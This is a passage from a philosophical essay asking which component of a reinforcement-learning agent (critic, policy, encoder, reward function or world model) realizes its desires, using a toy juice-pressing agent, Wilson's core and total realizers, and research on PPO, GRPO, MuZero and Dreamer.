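| Buttons, cups and juice | Background conditions | The agent needs something to act on | They may help determine what the desire is about |

The learning rule is the easiest part to place. Suppose an engineer reverses the sign in the policy's update, so that a positive prediction error lowers the preference for the action just taken. After a left press on the second trial, the critic would learn what it learned before, raising V(cup) to 0.75, but the probability of pressing left would fall to 0.39 instead of rising to 0.61. An agent that learns to avoid whatever its critic assigns a high value seems to dislike juice, if it has any attitude to juice at all. The same value can therefore contribute to a desire or to an aversion, depending on the learning rule.

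The policy belongs in the total realizer on any theory that ties desire to action. The reward theory does not tie desire to action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a theory of this kind has to allow for desires in a creature that by its nature can neither move nor feel, as long as it can represent things and learn in the right way, so the policy is unnecessary for the desire. Since Wilson does not require every part of a total realizer to contribute, the policy could still be included, but only because it belongs to the same system.

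The other components are made of hardware, so hardware does not fall into a single category. The memory cells that store 0.875 belong to the core, while the cells that store the preferences belong to the non-core part. The power supply, like the oxygen around a person, is only a background condition, because no adjustment to it would make the agent want something else.

An agent's training history is not part of its total realizer, because a total realizer is a state that the system is in now. The juice agent would work the same way if an engineer had typed in its numbers instead of training it. Butlin's account makes agency depend on history, and someone could say the same about desire. Anyone who thinks that the typed-in copy wants nothing must deny that the agent's present state is enough for desire.

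### How the encoder gives a desire its object

Two agents with identical critics can value different things. Suppose an engineer changes the juice agent's encoder after the third trial, so that it labels a cup of vinegar as state 1 instead of a cup of juice. At first the critic is unchanged and still stores 0.875 for state 1, but this is now a high estimate for vinegar. If vinegar brings no reward, the estimate will halve with each drink.

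On Schroeder's theory, a desire gets its content from the agent's capacity to represent the thing desired, so an agent that cannot represent juice cannot desire it, whatever its critic stores. The total realizer of a desire for juice must suffice for that desire, so it must include the encoder, which lets the agent represent juice.

The encoder also distinguishes a light that signals juice from a bell that signals water, which the critic's values alone could not do. But it does not connect the light with juice, so the juice agent still lacks the link that Pober requires.

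The encoder's output might even belong to the core. According to the review of Schroeder's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he holds that intrinsic desires are the representations themselves, provided they can send reward signals. He locates some in the orbitofrontal cortex, which helps to represent external objects, and others in the lateral hypothalamus, which registers how far the body is from its ideal levels of blood sugar, salt and so on. Their closest counterpart in an artificial agent would be what the encoder produces when the agent drinks juice, rather than any value in the critic.

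Pober defines a core realizer as the part unique to a phenomenon. This leads to a compromise in which the core of a robot's desire for juice would be the representation of juice and its high value together, which is more than the critic. If the robot also believes that there is juice in the fridge, the belief uses the same representation, but only the desire involves a high value. If the robot wants juice and water equally, the values are the same and only the representations differ.

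On Schroeder's view, it also matters which representations send the reward signals. The view implies that a hungry child reaching for a roll wants only the right blood sugar for its own sake, and wants the roll as a means to it. The reviewer reasonably finds this somewhat implausible. A robot rewarded whenever its battery was full would raise the same doubt about whether it wanted the charger for its own sake or only as a means to a full battery.

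### Is the world model a separate part?

The world model need not be a separate component, though engineers usually draw it as one. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026), the term covers everything from learned simulators to models that generate future observations and actions together. A single system trained to make predictions can therefore serve as both a world model and a policy.

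Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025), in *General agents need world models*, proved a more surprising result. Any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and it is possible to extract this model from the agent's policy alone. The theorem has three main conditions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, its rules do not change, and every state is reachable from every other.
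- The agent observes the environment fully, receives a goal as part of its input, and does not choose its actions at random.
- For every goal with up to n steps, where n is more than 1, the agent succeeds at least 1 − f times as often as the best possible agent. Here f is the failure rate.

If q is the true probability that an action in a given state leads to a particular next state, then the policy determines an estimate of q with an error of at most

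√(2q(1 − q) / ((n − 1)(1 − f)))

For example, if q is 0.9 and f is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.14 when n is 11 and about 0.045 when n is 101. Agents that can handle longer goals must therefore have more accurate models.

The extraction works by offering the robot a series of bets. Suppose each press of a button brings a cup of juice with probability 0.7, and the robot will press it ten times. The robot can aim for at most r cups or for more than r, and its first action commits it to one of these goals. If r is 6, the better bet is more than 6, which has a 65% chance. If r is 7, the better bet is at most 7, which has a 62% chance. A robot that always chooses the better bet will therefore switch to "at most r" when r reaches 7. From this switch, an observer can infer that the probability of juice is between about 0.65 and 0.74, without looking inside the robot or finding a component that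 stores this probability.

Richens and colleagues also tried a simplified version of the method on agents that did not meet the theorem's conditions. The environment had 20 states and 5 actions, and each agent failed completely at some goals. The method still recovered the environment's rules with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

None of this applies to the juice agent, which receives no goals as input and has only one choice. An observer who knew only that it presses left 69% of the time could not work out that pressing left leads to a cup. Richens and colleagues similarly proved that no procedure can extract a world model from the policy of an agent that is competent only at goals it must reach in the next step.

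For a general agent like the robot, however, the theorem undermines the table's separate rows for the policy and the world model. If the total realizer includes everything that produces the robot's choices, it includes enough information to predict what those choices will lead to, even if nobody built a world model into the robot. But the theorem doesn't show where in the robot that information is. Richens and colleagues use "policy" to mean the whole mapping from histories and goals to actions, which in some agents involves planning with a separate world model. So we can't conclude that the component engineers call the actor always contains a world model.

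It also does not follow that the agent uses the information as we use beliefs. In the proceedings version of the paper, Richens and colleagues write that general agents "are" world models. In another version, *General agents contain world models* (2025), they write "contain" instead and point out that the theorem proves that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it. On Lewis's method, the total realizer of a desire includes states that play the role of belief, and information does not automatically play that role because an observer can extract it from the agent's choices.

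The model may also be patchy. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved that an agent that is less than optimal and always makes the same choice for a given state and goal cannot stay within any fixed failure rate below 100% on goals of every length. They therefore test an agent's knowledge one transition at a time, and note that an agent can succeed with a completely wrong model of things its task does not involve. The total realizer of the robot's desire for juice might include accurate predictions about the fridge and very inaccurate ones about the garden.

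*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that sometimes choose at random and to agents that observe only part of their environment, provided that the failure rate is below one half. The goals in this proof concern the real state of the environment, so an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes notes that if the goals concern only what the agent observes, even an optimal agent need not know the underlying world. This limits how far the theorem applies to desire, because if agents can desire only what they can represent, goals about what they observe may be the relevant ones.

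### Desires that extend beyond the agent

Wilson calls a total realization entity-bounded if its non-core part lies entirely within the individual that has the property, and wide if it doesn't. Fitness, an organism's tendency to survive and reproduce, has a wide realization. Two physically identical organisms can differ in fitness because they live in different places, yet fitness is still a property of the organism. Wilson thinks pain and fear are probably entity-bounded, but beliefs and desires are often wide.

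One reason comes from Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about a planet called Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Your exact double there would have thoughts about that liquid, not water. Similarly, we could connect a copy of the juice agent to a machine that dispenses sugar water, which its sensor cannot distinguish from juice. If the copy wants sugar water, then the cup's contents help determine what the agent wants, and so belong in the total realizer.

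The reward function raises the same issue in a more practical form. If it is a non-core part of the total realizer and lies in the environment, as textbooks say, then the agent's desire is realized partly outside the agent. This is no more absurd than wide fitness, but the boundary is suspiciously easy to move. An engineer could put the reward function in the file that simulates the buttons or in the file that runs the critic. The agent would behave the same way, but its desire would be realized widely in the first case and within the agent's own bounds (entity-bounded) in the second.

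The textbook convention does not help much, because it treats anything the agent cannot change at will as external. Applied strictly, it would also put the juice agent's learning rule and discount factor outside the agent, since the agent cannot change those at will either. People can't choose which foods taste sweet to them, but nobody thinks this puts their sense of taste outside them.

If the reward function is the core realizer, as some of the experiments on the juice agent suggested, the realization is what Wilson calls radically wide, meaning that even its core is not entirely within the individual. Wilson's examples are social actions, such as voting or withdrawing money from a bank. When Jane signs a check, the pen and paper are part of what she does, not just conditions that make it possible.

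The comparison with Jane shows a problem with treating the desire for juice as radically wide. According to Wilson, signing the check is Jane's action because most of its core is something she does, moving her hand across the paper. The agent, by contrast, contributes nothing to a reward function that lies wholly outside it. Suppose an engineer changes the reward for drinking to 0 overnight. If the external reward function is the core, the agent loses its desire for juice, although nothing inside it has changed. Fitness can also change overnight, if a storm destroys a habitat, but we rely on desires to explain what agents do next, and the new reward function makes no difference to the agent's next press. So anyone who takes the reward function to be the core has a good reason to count it as part of the agent.

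An external reward function may also express what someone else wants. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) examines the claim that all goals can be understood as maximizing reward, and it separates two cases. With "subjective goals", the agent can find the reward in its own observations or compute it from them. With "objective goals", a designer has the preferences and sends the agent a reward that reflects them, perhaps based on things the agent can't observe. The paper proves that, in the subjective case, a suitable reward function exists if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms, one of which rules out preferences that run in a circle. It then adapts this result to the designer's preferences. Much the same mathematics covers both cases, so we can't use it to determine whose goals a reward function expresses.

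The juice agent's goals are subjective in this sense, because it can observe that it is drinking from the cup. But suppose an engineer watches through a camera and rewards the agent only for orange juice, while the encoder labels every kind of juice the same. V(cup) would fluctuate around the proportion of cups that contained orange juice. The preference for orange juice would be the engineer's, and we could attribute to the agent at most a desire for juice.

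### How much can count as background?

One way to avoid wide realizations is to treat everything outside the agent as a background condition. Wilson objects that nothing would then stop us from treating more of the agent as background too. A single neuron firing in someone's head could totally realize pain, anxiety or the belief that trees are green, given the right background for each. Wilson takes this to refute the proposal, since the neuron's own state would not be sufficient for any of them.

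Likewise, the critic does not totally realize the desire for juice by itself, because what its output represents and contributes to depends on the rest of the agent. Elsewhere, the number 0.875 could be a forecaster's probability of rain or a student's test score. Even within the juice agent, it could be an estimate for vinegar if the encoder were different, or contribute to an aversion if the learning rule were reversed.

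These examples suggest a test that Wilson does not propose. A component belongs to the total realizer if changing it could turn the desire into a different attitude while the agent kept running. By this test, the encoder and the learning rule belong to the total realizer, but the power supply does not. If Putnam is right, the contents of the cup would belong too, so the test does not by itself confine the total realizer to the agent.

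### Why the agent has the desire

The critic could be the core realizer of a desire for juice without itself wanting juice, just as a damaged knee can be the whole reason someone limps without itself limping. Wilson ascribes mental states to individuals even when the realizations of those states extend into the surroundings. People and other organisms are unified and have boundaries, and they persist through time in a way that their subsystems and the wider systems around them do not. Wilson contrasts this view with a suggestion by Andy Clark and David Chalmers that if the mind extends beyond the body, the self may extend too.

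Another reason to prefer the whole in the juice agent's case is that a desire for juice succeeds when the agent gets juice, while a critic succeeds when its estimates are accurate. If the juice ran out for good, the critic's estimates would eventually fall to 0 and be perfectly accurate, but the agent would still have no juice. Pober can accept this distinction, because a desire identified with its core realizer could be a state of the critic and still belong to the agent.

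What counts as the individual is less clear when an agent is software. Engineers often speed up training by running many copies of a policy at once that all send their experience to a single critic. If each copy is an agent, then many agents share one core realizer, which lies outside most or all of them, and their desires are radically wide after all. If the whole arrangement is one agent, it presses many buttons in many places at once. Wilson's criteria suit actual creatures, mainly people and other organisms, and do not settle how many agents want juice in a case like this.

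## Agents whose critic is discarded, absent or used for planning

The argument for the critic assumes that a critic trains the agent's policy and that the agent keeps both. But engineers often delete the critic when training ends, and some training methods never use one. In other agents, the critic's estimates help choose every action. If the critic is the core realizer of desire, these differences should affect what the agents want, or whether they want anything.

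We can compare the designs by removing an agent's critic, or by making the juice worthless and seeing whether the agent still goes after it. Psychologists use a version of the second test, called devaluation, to distinguish goal-directed actions from habits. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice learned to press a lever for one flavor of a liquid food. Before one test, each mouse could drink that flavor for 45 minutes, and before another it could drink a different flavor. The lever gave no food in either test, so the mice could not learn by pressing that the food had lost its appeal. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavor they had worked for, which suggests that their pressing was goal-directed, since a habit would have continued regardless.

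However, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that researchers can mistake goal-directed actions for habits when the devaluation procedure is too weak.

Suppose that after the third trial an engineer devalues the juice completely by handing the juice agent one cup after another, without the light or the buttons, and with no reward for drinking. V(cup) falls to almost 0. When the light next comes on, the agent still presses left with a probability of 0.69, because its policy selects actions without using the critic. By the psychologists' test, the pressing is already a habit, even though the agent still has its critic.

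### Deleting the critic after training

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), one of the most common actor-critic methods, trains a policy and a critic together. According to *Don't throw away your value model!* (2023), most researchers and engineers then deploy only the policy. This saves a lot of memory when the critic is large. *T1* (2026) describes an agent trained with PPO for long tasks in a computer terminal. Its policy and critic had 122 billion parameters each.

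If an engineer deletes the juice agent's critic after the third trial, the agent can no longer compute a prediction error. Its preferences stay at 0.400 and −0.400, and it presses left with probability 0.69 indefinitely, even if the juice stops producing reward.

If the critic stays in place when the juice stops producing reward, the probability of pressing left rises to 0.73 before it starts to fall, as in the comparison with the critic transplant. It rises because, when the agent presses left for the fourth time, the critic still assigns a value of 0.875 to the cup and only 0.45 to the light. The error is therefore (0.9 × 0.875) − 0.45, or about 0.34, which makes the policy favor left more. When the agent then drinks and gets no reward, the error is −0.875, but this comes one step too late to affect the preference for the button and only lowers V(cup) to 0.44.

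On the fifth press, the discounted value of the cup is 0.39, while V(light) has risen to 0.62. The error is now −0.23, and the preference for left begins to fall. The loss of reward takes one trial to affect the value of the cup and another to affect the policy. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* describes this as a general limitation of model-free systems, which cannot adjust their policies to a change in the environment until they have directly experienced its long-term consequences.

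The probability never returns to 0.50. If the agent keeps pressing left, the probability levels off at about 0.55, because by then both values are close to 0 and there is almost no error to learn from. So even an agent with a working critic keeps a slight tendency to press for juice that has long been worthless.

A designer could also keep the critic but switch off learning. The agent would then behave exactly as if the critic were gone. Someone who thinks that deleting the critic ends the desire should probably say that the desire ended when learning was switched off.

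### A planner that consults its values before acting

MuZero, a system that learned to play board games and Atari games, uses value estimates for planning. *OptionZero* (2025) describes MuZero's three networks. A representation network encodes the current observation, a dynamics network predicts what would follow from an action, and a prediction network estimates a value and action probabilities for each imagined state.

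Before each move, MuZero runs many simulations. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, divides each simulation into four phases. MuZero follows a promising path through the states it has already imagined (selection), adds a new state at the end (expansion), estimates that state's value (evaluation) and uses the estimate to revise its assessment of every step on the path (backup). It chooses the path by adding each action's current estimated value to a bonus, which is higher for actions to which the policy gives a high probability and for actions the search has rarely tried. The search then guides the real move. *TransZero* (2025), which speeds up the search by expanding many states in parallel, notes that running every simulation to the end is infeasible in complex environments, so MuZero relies on the value estimate for everything beyond the last imagined state.

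We can turn the juice agent into a simple planner by giving it a world model in which left leads to the cup and right ends the trial. It looks one step ahead and computes a value of 0.9 × 0.875, or about 0.79, for left and 0 for right. If it applies the softmax formula to these values, it presses left with a probability of 0.69, which happens to match the standard agent. But if the engineer first gives it worthless juice until V(cup) is 0, the probability is 0.50 the next time the light comes on, so the planner passes the devaluation test that the standard agent failed.

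This is the best case for the critic so far. The planner's estimate of the cup helps cause each press, as Pober's argument from timing requires. The world model also supplies a link between the light and the cup that the standard agent lacks.

How much the critic matters still depends on how far ahead the planner looks. If the planner looked two steps ahead and could predict rewards, it would predict the drink and compute left's value as 0.9 × 1 without using V(cup). The critic matters most when the search has to stop early, as it does in a complicated game. A planner could do without a critic in a game short enough to search to the end.

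*Don't throw away your value model!* proposes keeping the critic that is normally discarded after PPO training and using it to guide a search through possible continuations of a text. The same trained network can therefore help choose every word in one agent and have no use in another, and we couldn't tell which by examining the critic alone.

### One table that both evaluates and chooses

In Q-learning, the agent stores a table of values for each action in each state and usually picks the action with the highest value. It has no separate policy, so if someone erased the table, the agent would have no basis for choosing actions.

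After three left presses, a Q-learning version of the juice agent has a value of 0.45 for pressing left, 0 for pressing right and 0.875 for drinking. The table below compares it with the other designs after the reward for drinking drops to 0 at the start of the fourth trial. It assumes that all the agents press left every time and that the planner and the Q-learner choose with the softmax formula.

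| Design | Probability of left before trial 4 | After press 4 | After press 5 | After press 6 | After press 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic deleted | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Critic trains the policy | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Planner looks one step ahead | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Q-learning | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Like the standard agent, the Q-learner first becomes more likely to press left, then less likely. It chooses actions by their values, but the value of pressing left can only reflect the changed value of drinking on a later trial. So using the critic to choose actions isn't enough to pass the devaluation test. The planner passes because it recalculates the value of pressing left each time the light comes on.

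Using one table for two jobs also tends to make Q-learning too optimistic. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) attributes this to using "the same values both to select and to evaluate an action". Suppose ten buttons are all worth 0 but the agent's estimates are slightly off. The highest estimate will probably be above 0, and the agent will choose that button and use the inflated estimate to update the value of the previous action. Double Q-learning reduces this bias by learning two sets of values, using one to pick the best next action and the other to estimate its worth. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) continues this line of work with neural networks.

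A single table seems ideal for the single-component view, since it both evaluates outcomes and produces behavior. With two tables, it is less clear what counts as the core. The original version of Double Q-learning updates one of the two at random with each new experience, so neither has a permanent role as chooser or evaluator. The natural answer is that the core consists of both.

### Replacing the critic with a group average

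Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) trains a policy without a critic. It replaces the critic's estimate with one based on the scores of a group of answers. Such a critic is typically as large as the policy, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The company DeepSeek used GRPO for the reasoning model that *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes.

The model writes several answers to the same question (16 in the case of DeepSeek-R1), and each answer receives a reward. The advantage of an answer then does the work of the prediction error:

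advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose there are four answers, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training makes the two correct answers more likely and the other two less likely. If only one answer were correct, its advantage would be about +1.73. A success counts for more when the group does badly, just as it would if a critic had estimated a low reward.

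The same numbers could come from four untrained copies of the juice agent that press left, right, right and left. Averaging their updates, with a step size of 1, would raise the preference for left by 0.5, lower the preference for right by 0.5 and raise the probability of left from 0.50 to 0.73. The agent would have learned to press for juice without ever storing a value for the cup. (This leaves out two parts of DeepSeek's formula that keep the policy from changing too much.)

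A group average doesn't record how much reward there used to be, as a critic does. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an answer's advantage under GRPO depends entirely on how it compares with the other answers to the same prompt. Suppose juice stops being rewarded after this first round. All four copies now get 0 whichever button they press, so no press is better or worse than the average and the policy has nothing to learn from. It keeps pressing left 73% of the time, even with continued training. A critic would have produced negative errors, because its estimates would still reflect the earlier rewards.

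Some agents with critics are similar to GRPO because they use the critic only as a standard of comparison, as GRPO uses the group average. The settings in *T1* make the critic's later estimates cancel out, so the policy learns from the total reward that followed an action, minus the critic's estimate from before the action. With these settings, the juice agent's policy would have started to favor left on the first trial, when V(cup) was still 0, instead of on the second.

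Critics can also be surprisingly poor at tracking progress. *TPPO* (2026) tested whether the critics of reasoning models can detect if an answer is getting better or worse as the model writes it, by checking whether the critic's estimates moved in the same direction as estimates from sample completions of the unfinished answer. Standard critics got the direction right about 51% of the time, barely better than chance, and a redesigned critic did two to three percentage points better. A critic that can barely distinguish progress from setbacks is not an obvious choice for the core of a desire to get the answer right, though it could still estimate the overall chance of success quite well.

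### An agent trained in its own imagination

The Dreamer agents have a world model, a critic and a policy, and they use the world model mainly for training. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) report in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* that the critic and policy of the third version learn from imagined sequences of events. When the agent acts in its real environment, the policy picks each action "without lookahead", so an agent can have a world model and still not plan.

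*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, which learned to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft from recordings of human players, without playing the game during training. A large network, the transformer, first learned to predict what happens next in the recordings. Two small networks attached to it then learned to predict the players' actions (the policy head) and the rewards for 20 tasks (the reward head). The researchers then added a value head, which is the critic, and kept the transformer fixed while the policy and value heads learned from imagined play.

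The last column of this table is an inference from the design.

| Part of Dreamer 4 | What it does | Needed to play the game? |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Compresses each video frame | Yes |
| Transformer | Predicts what comes next, and supplies the information the policy head uses | Yes, but it need not imagine any futures |
| Policy head | Chooses mouse and keyboard actions | Yes |
| Reward head | Predicts the reward for a task | No |
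| Value head (critic) | Estimates future reward | No |

Hafner and colleagues ran 1,000 hour-long games, each in a new random world. The agent made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found a diamond in 0.7%. Imagination training had improved the policy most at the harder stages. The agent used the critic only during training, before it played these games.

The agent also receives the current task as part of its input, so the same fixed policy can seek wood at one moment and iron at another. If the agent has a desire for iron, its realizer must include this input as well as the trained network, because the network doesn't change when the task does.

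### Is it only a habit once the critic is gone?

Someone who thinks the critic is the core realizer could say that the desire ends when the critic is removed, leaving only a habit. This seems right for the juice agent, since nothing that happens to the juice can change how often the agent presses. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* gives a reason to distinguish desire from habit in this way. It argues that model-free learning is a poor account of habit because the value of outcomes drives the learning, whereas a habit doesn't depend on outcomes. By that standard, the agent has more than a habit only while it has a working critic.

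*Goal-directed, habitual and Pavlovian prosocial behavior* uses actor-critic models, critic included, to describe the habitual system itself. *Hierarchical Action Control* counts an action as goal-directed only if it is sensitive to both the value of its outcome and whether the action still causes that outcome. The standard juice agent adjusts to changes in either only after several more trials. Saying that it loses a desire when it loses its critic therefore assumes that this slow adjustment is enough for a desire.

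An experiment on mice provides a partial biological parallel. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) trained mice to go left or right depending on the pitch of a sound (*Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*). In one brain region, the tail of the striatum, dopamine tracked how unexpected the mouse's own movement was, and did not respond significantly to unexpectedly large or small rewards. Stimulating this signal made the mice more likely to repeat the movement when they heard the same sound. A drug that impairs learning, given in this region, made untrained mice learn poorly, but trained mice performed as well as before. Shutting down the region did impair trained mice.

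Trained mice, like the juice agent without a critic, could evidently still use what they had learned when learning was blocked. But the mice had a teaching signal that strengthens repeated actions regardless of their value, and Greenstreet and colleagues found that such a signal cannot support reward-guided learning by itself. The juice agent's preference for left came entirely from reward prediction errors, and repeatedly pressing left does not strengthen it once the critic is gone, so if the preference is a habit, it is an unusual one.

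More seriously, "habit" poorly describes what many larger agents do without a critic. Pineda-Oliva's habits consist of one fixed response to one specific stimulus. Dreamer 4, however, finds its way through worlds it has never seen, using thousands of different actions. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version of DeepSeek's model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, never had a critic. As its accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, it began to check its work and try other approaches.

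A deployed language model can also adjust to new information without further training. If its prompt states that the left button now dispenses vinegar, it can press the right one. Changing its reward function would have no effect, because nothing in the deployed model uses rewards. The result of the devaluation test for such a model therefore depends on whether we change the reward or tell the model about the outcome. Telling the model is closer to what happens to a person who learns that the juice has gone bad, and the model can respond without a critic.

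### Does the core move to the policy?

If these agents still have desires, perhaps the policy has become the core realizer. An advantage of this view is that deleting an unused file doesn't end a desire when the agent's behavior hasn't changed. But it is then hard to explain why the policy wasn't the core realizer all along, since its preferences were 0.400 and −0.400 both before and after the deletion.

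This is not a contradiction on Wilson's account, because what counts as the core depends on the rest of the system and on the questions we ask. Pober would have more trouble with it, since he identifies a mental state with its core realizer. For him, deleting the critic would replace the agent's desire for juice with a different state that was also a desire for juice, even though the agent's behavior had not changed. The view also brings back the problem of the artificial Radioman, since we would now have as much reason to attribute a desire for juice to the program with typed-in preferences as to the agent.

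This objection might not apply to a large policy, because the policy might contain something like a critic. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) gives a reason to expect this. In an idealized setting, the logarithm of the probability that the best policy gives an action is proportional to the action's value minus the value of the state, so a good policy would carry some information about value, but not all of it. For example, the policy would be the same whether left and right were worth 5.9 and 5 or 0.9 and 0.

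Xu and colleagues trained a small network to predict from a language model's internal activity whether the model would answer correctly. They found that less than 1% of the neurons in a layer were enough to make this prediction, and named them value neurons. They switched off the top 1% in single layers of a model that had learned mathematics through reinforcement learning. Its accuracy fell from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37%, depending on the layer, whereas switching off the same number of random neurons made almost no difference. Factual recall changed little in the layer where they tested it.

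These results suggest that deleting the critic doesn't remove every estimate of value from an agent, but Xu and colleagues call their causal evidence preliminary. The value neurons may overlap with neurons whose activity is unusually large, so switching them off could harm the model for reasons unrelated to value. Predicting success is also different from wanting it, just as a student can know that an exam is going badly without caring. To show that value neurons are the core of a desire, researchers would have to find that changing them alters what the model pursues, rather than how well it reasons.

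### Different cores in different designs

It may be better to accept that the core differs from design to design. In a planner that looks only a little way ahead, the core would be the value estimates, perhaps together with the reward predictions. In a Q-learner it would be its table of values, and in an agent without a critic it would be some part of the policy. Functionalists already accept that human pain and Martian pain can have different realizers, so they have no general reason to object to this variation.

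The phrase "producing or sustaining" in Wilson's definition of the core fits this view well. A core realizer has to be part of the system's present state, so a deleted critic doesn't qualify, even though it produced the tendency to press left. If the agent still wants juice, the policy is the obvious candidate, since it sustains that tendency. In the planner, the critic helps produce each press as it happens, much as a heart produces blood pressure. While the standard agent is still learning, the critic produces changes in a tendency that the policy sustains, so both qualify under "producing or sustaining".

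However, the definition can't settle whether the desire survives the loss of the critic. It specifies what to look for in a system that has a certain property, such as wanting juice, and the dispute is over whether an agent without a critic has that property.

Allowing different cores raises two problems. The original claim about the critic then applies only to certain designs, and it is most plausible for planners, not for the standard actor-critic agent that suggested it. We also need some other account of what makes all these states desires for juice. If the role of a desire includes learning from outcomes, agents that no longer learn don't have desires. If it includes only a flexible tendency to get the juice, they may have them, but then the role is close to that of the motivational theory, which never supported the claim about the critic. Pober thinks that narrow categories of belief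 probably have a common core, and would presumably hope for the same with desire. But the four versions of the juice agent would not all share a core, even though they have the same light, buttons and juice, and it is hard to think of a narrower category.

*T1* describes the reverse of deleting the critic. Before the main training, the researchers trained a critic and a policy together, saved only the critic, and used it to start training the main agent. If the critic is always the core of an agent's desires, the core of the first agent's desires passed to the second. If the core depends on the agent's design, the saved critic was not the core of any desire while it was stored on disk, because no agent existed then to have the desire.

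## Whether the distinction settles the disagreement

Researchers who want AI systems to share human values also disagree about the critic. In one online discussion, a participant proposed that human preferences are largely the output of a critic in the brain, roughly the amygdala and related regions below the cortex. On this view, even valuing freedom consists of the critic predicting reward in response to the idea of freedom. The proposal had a practical purpose, since if one component of an AI system held its values, engineers could read and edit them there instead of rewarding good behavior and guessing what the system had learned.

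Another participant objected that heroin would excite the reward system even of someone who avoids it, but that it would be wrong to say this person prefers heroin. The tendency to avoid it is in the actor, as a result of everything the critic has reinforced over the person's life. If the person became an addict and began to value heroin, that change would be in the actor too. The first participant replied that the change would be in both components. Because the critic trains the actor, it controls behavior except where the actor generalizes badly from its training. When people think ahead, the critic controls behavior directly, because it estimates how good each predicted outcome would be.

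Some of this disagreement comes from using "critic" for both the reward function and the learned value estimates. Suppose the juice agent could get a cup of something ten times as rewarding as juice, but had never tried it. The reward function would assign 10 to drinking it, while the critic's value for the cup would still be 0. Similarly, someone who has never taken heroin may have a critic that favors it no more than their actor does, even though their reward function would respond strongly if they took it. So the case of the person who avoids heroin counts against locating preferences in the reward function, but not clearly against locating them in the critic.

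The case of the addict is harder to explain away, because by then both the critic and the actor have changed. The first participant suggested that what the addict does depends on what comes to mind. If the addict thinks only of the drug, the critic's estimate is high. If the addict also pictures withdrawal and its consequences, the critic's low estimates for those count against taking it. This explanation is plausible for someone who deliberates, but it doesn't apply to an agent that never predicts anything.

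Steven Byrnes's account in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* has the same limitation. It maps desires onto the value function and reward model of an agent that plans. Byrnes uses "desire" for everything that leads an agent to do one thing rather than another when both are possible and under consideration, including the urge to smoke another cigarette. He considers it almost true by definition that the brain chooses whichever available plan is more desirable. On this view, people who say they didn't want to exercise but did it anyway must have found a way of thinking about exercise that made it desirable on balance.

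In a planner, whatever leads the agent to choose one plan over another includes its value estimates, so Byrnes's definition and his mapping agree. In the juice agent they come apart, because only the policy's preferences affect which button it presses. If the definition applies to the juice agent at all, it picks out the policy. (It may not apply, since the agent doesn't consider its options.)

### A proposed peace

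One could try to use the distinction between core and total realizers to reconcile the two participants. On this proposal, both were right, because one was describing the core realizer of a preference and the other was pointing out that the core is not the total realizer. Neither of them put it this way, and the proposal is an inference from Wilson's definitions, but it fits some of what they said. The claim that the critic is in charge is close to saying that it plays the crucial causal role, and the claim that an excited critic is not yet a preference is close to saying that a core realizer isn't sufficient.

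Whether the distinction settles the disagreement depends on which distributed view is meant. On a modest version, the critic can't produce desire without other components, and anyone who accepts the distinction can agree with that. On a stronger version, no component has the crucial role by itself, so even the core consists of several parts. This contradicts the claim that the critic is the core, and calling the whole agent the total realizer doesn't remove the contradiction. The participant who brought up heroin made a third claim, that some preferences are in the actor, which is still a single-component view but with the actor in place of the critic.

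The two sides may not even agree about the total realizer. Wilson says that what we should say about how pain is realized depends entirely on our theory of pain, because the theory specifies which system realizes it. If a theory defines pain partly by causes and effects outside the body, then pain has a wide realization. The same presumably holds for desire, since the motivational theory requires a total realizer to include a policy and the reward theory does not. Two people who both say the total realizer contains more than the critic may therefore mean different systems.

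### What is left without the word "realize"

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), David Chalmers describes a way to find out how much of a dispute is about words. He borrows an example from William James, in which a man circles a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. Whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "going round" means. He does if it means being north, east, south and west of the squirrel in turn, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it. Once people have distinguished these meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

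Chalmers's method of elimination tests whether a dispute is verbal by banning the disputed word and asking the parties to state some part of their disagreement without it. If they can, and the new disagreement isn't itself about words, the original dispute was at least partly about the facts. If they can't, it was probably verbal. The ban should include closely related words, since otherwise the same dispute can continue in other words. In this case, the banned words are "realize", "core", "total" and "constitute".

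The table shows how someone who locates desire in the critic and someone who holds the stronger distributed view would answer the test. These answers are inferred from the two positions.

| Question without the banned words | Critic view | Strong distributed view | Do they still disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the critic's stored numbers want juice if nothing else existed? | No | No | No |
| Does the agent need other components to want juice? | Yes | Yes | No |
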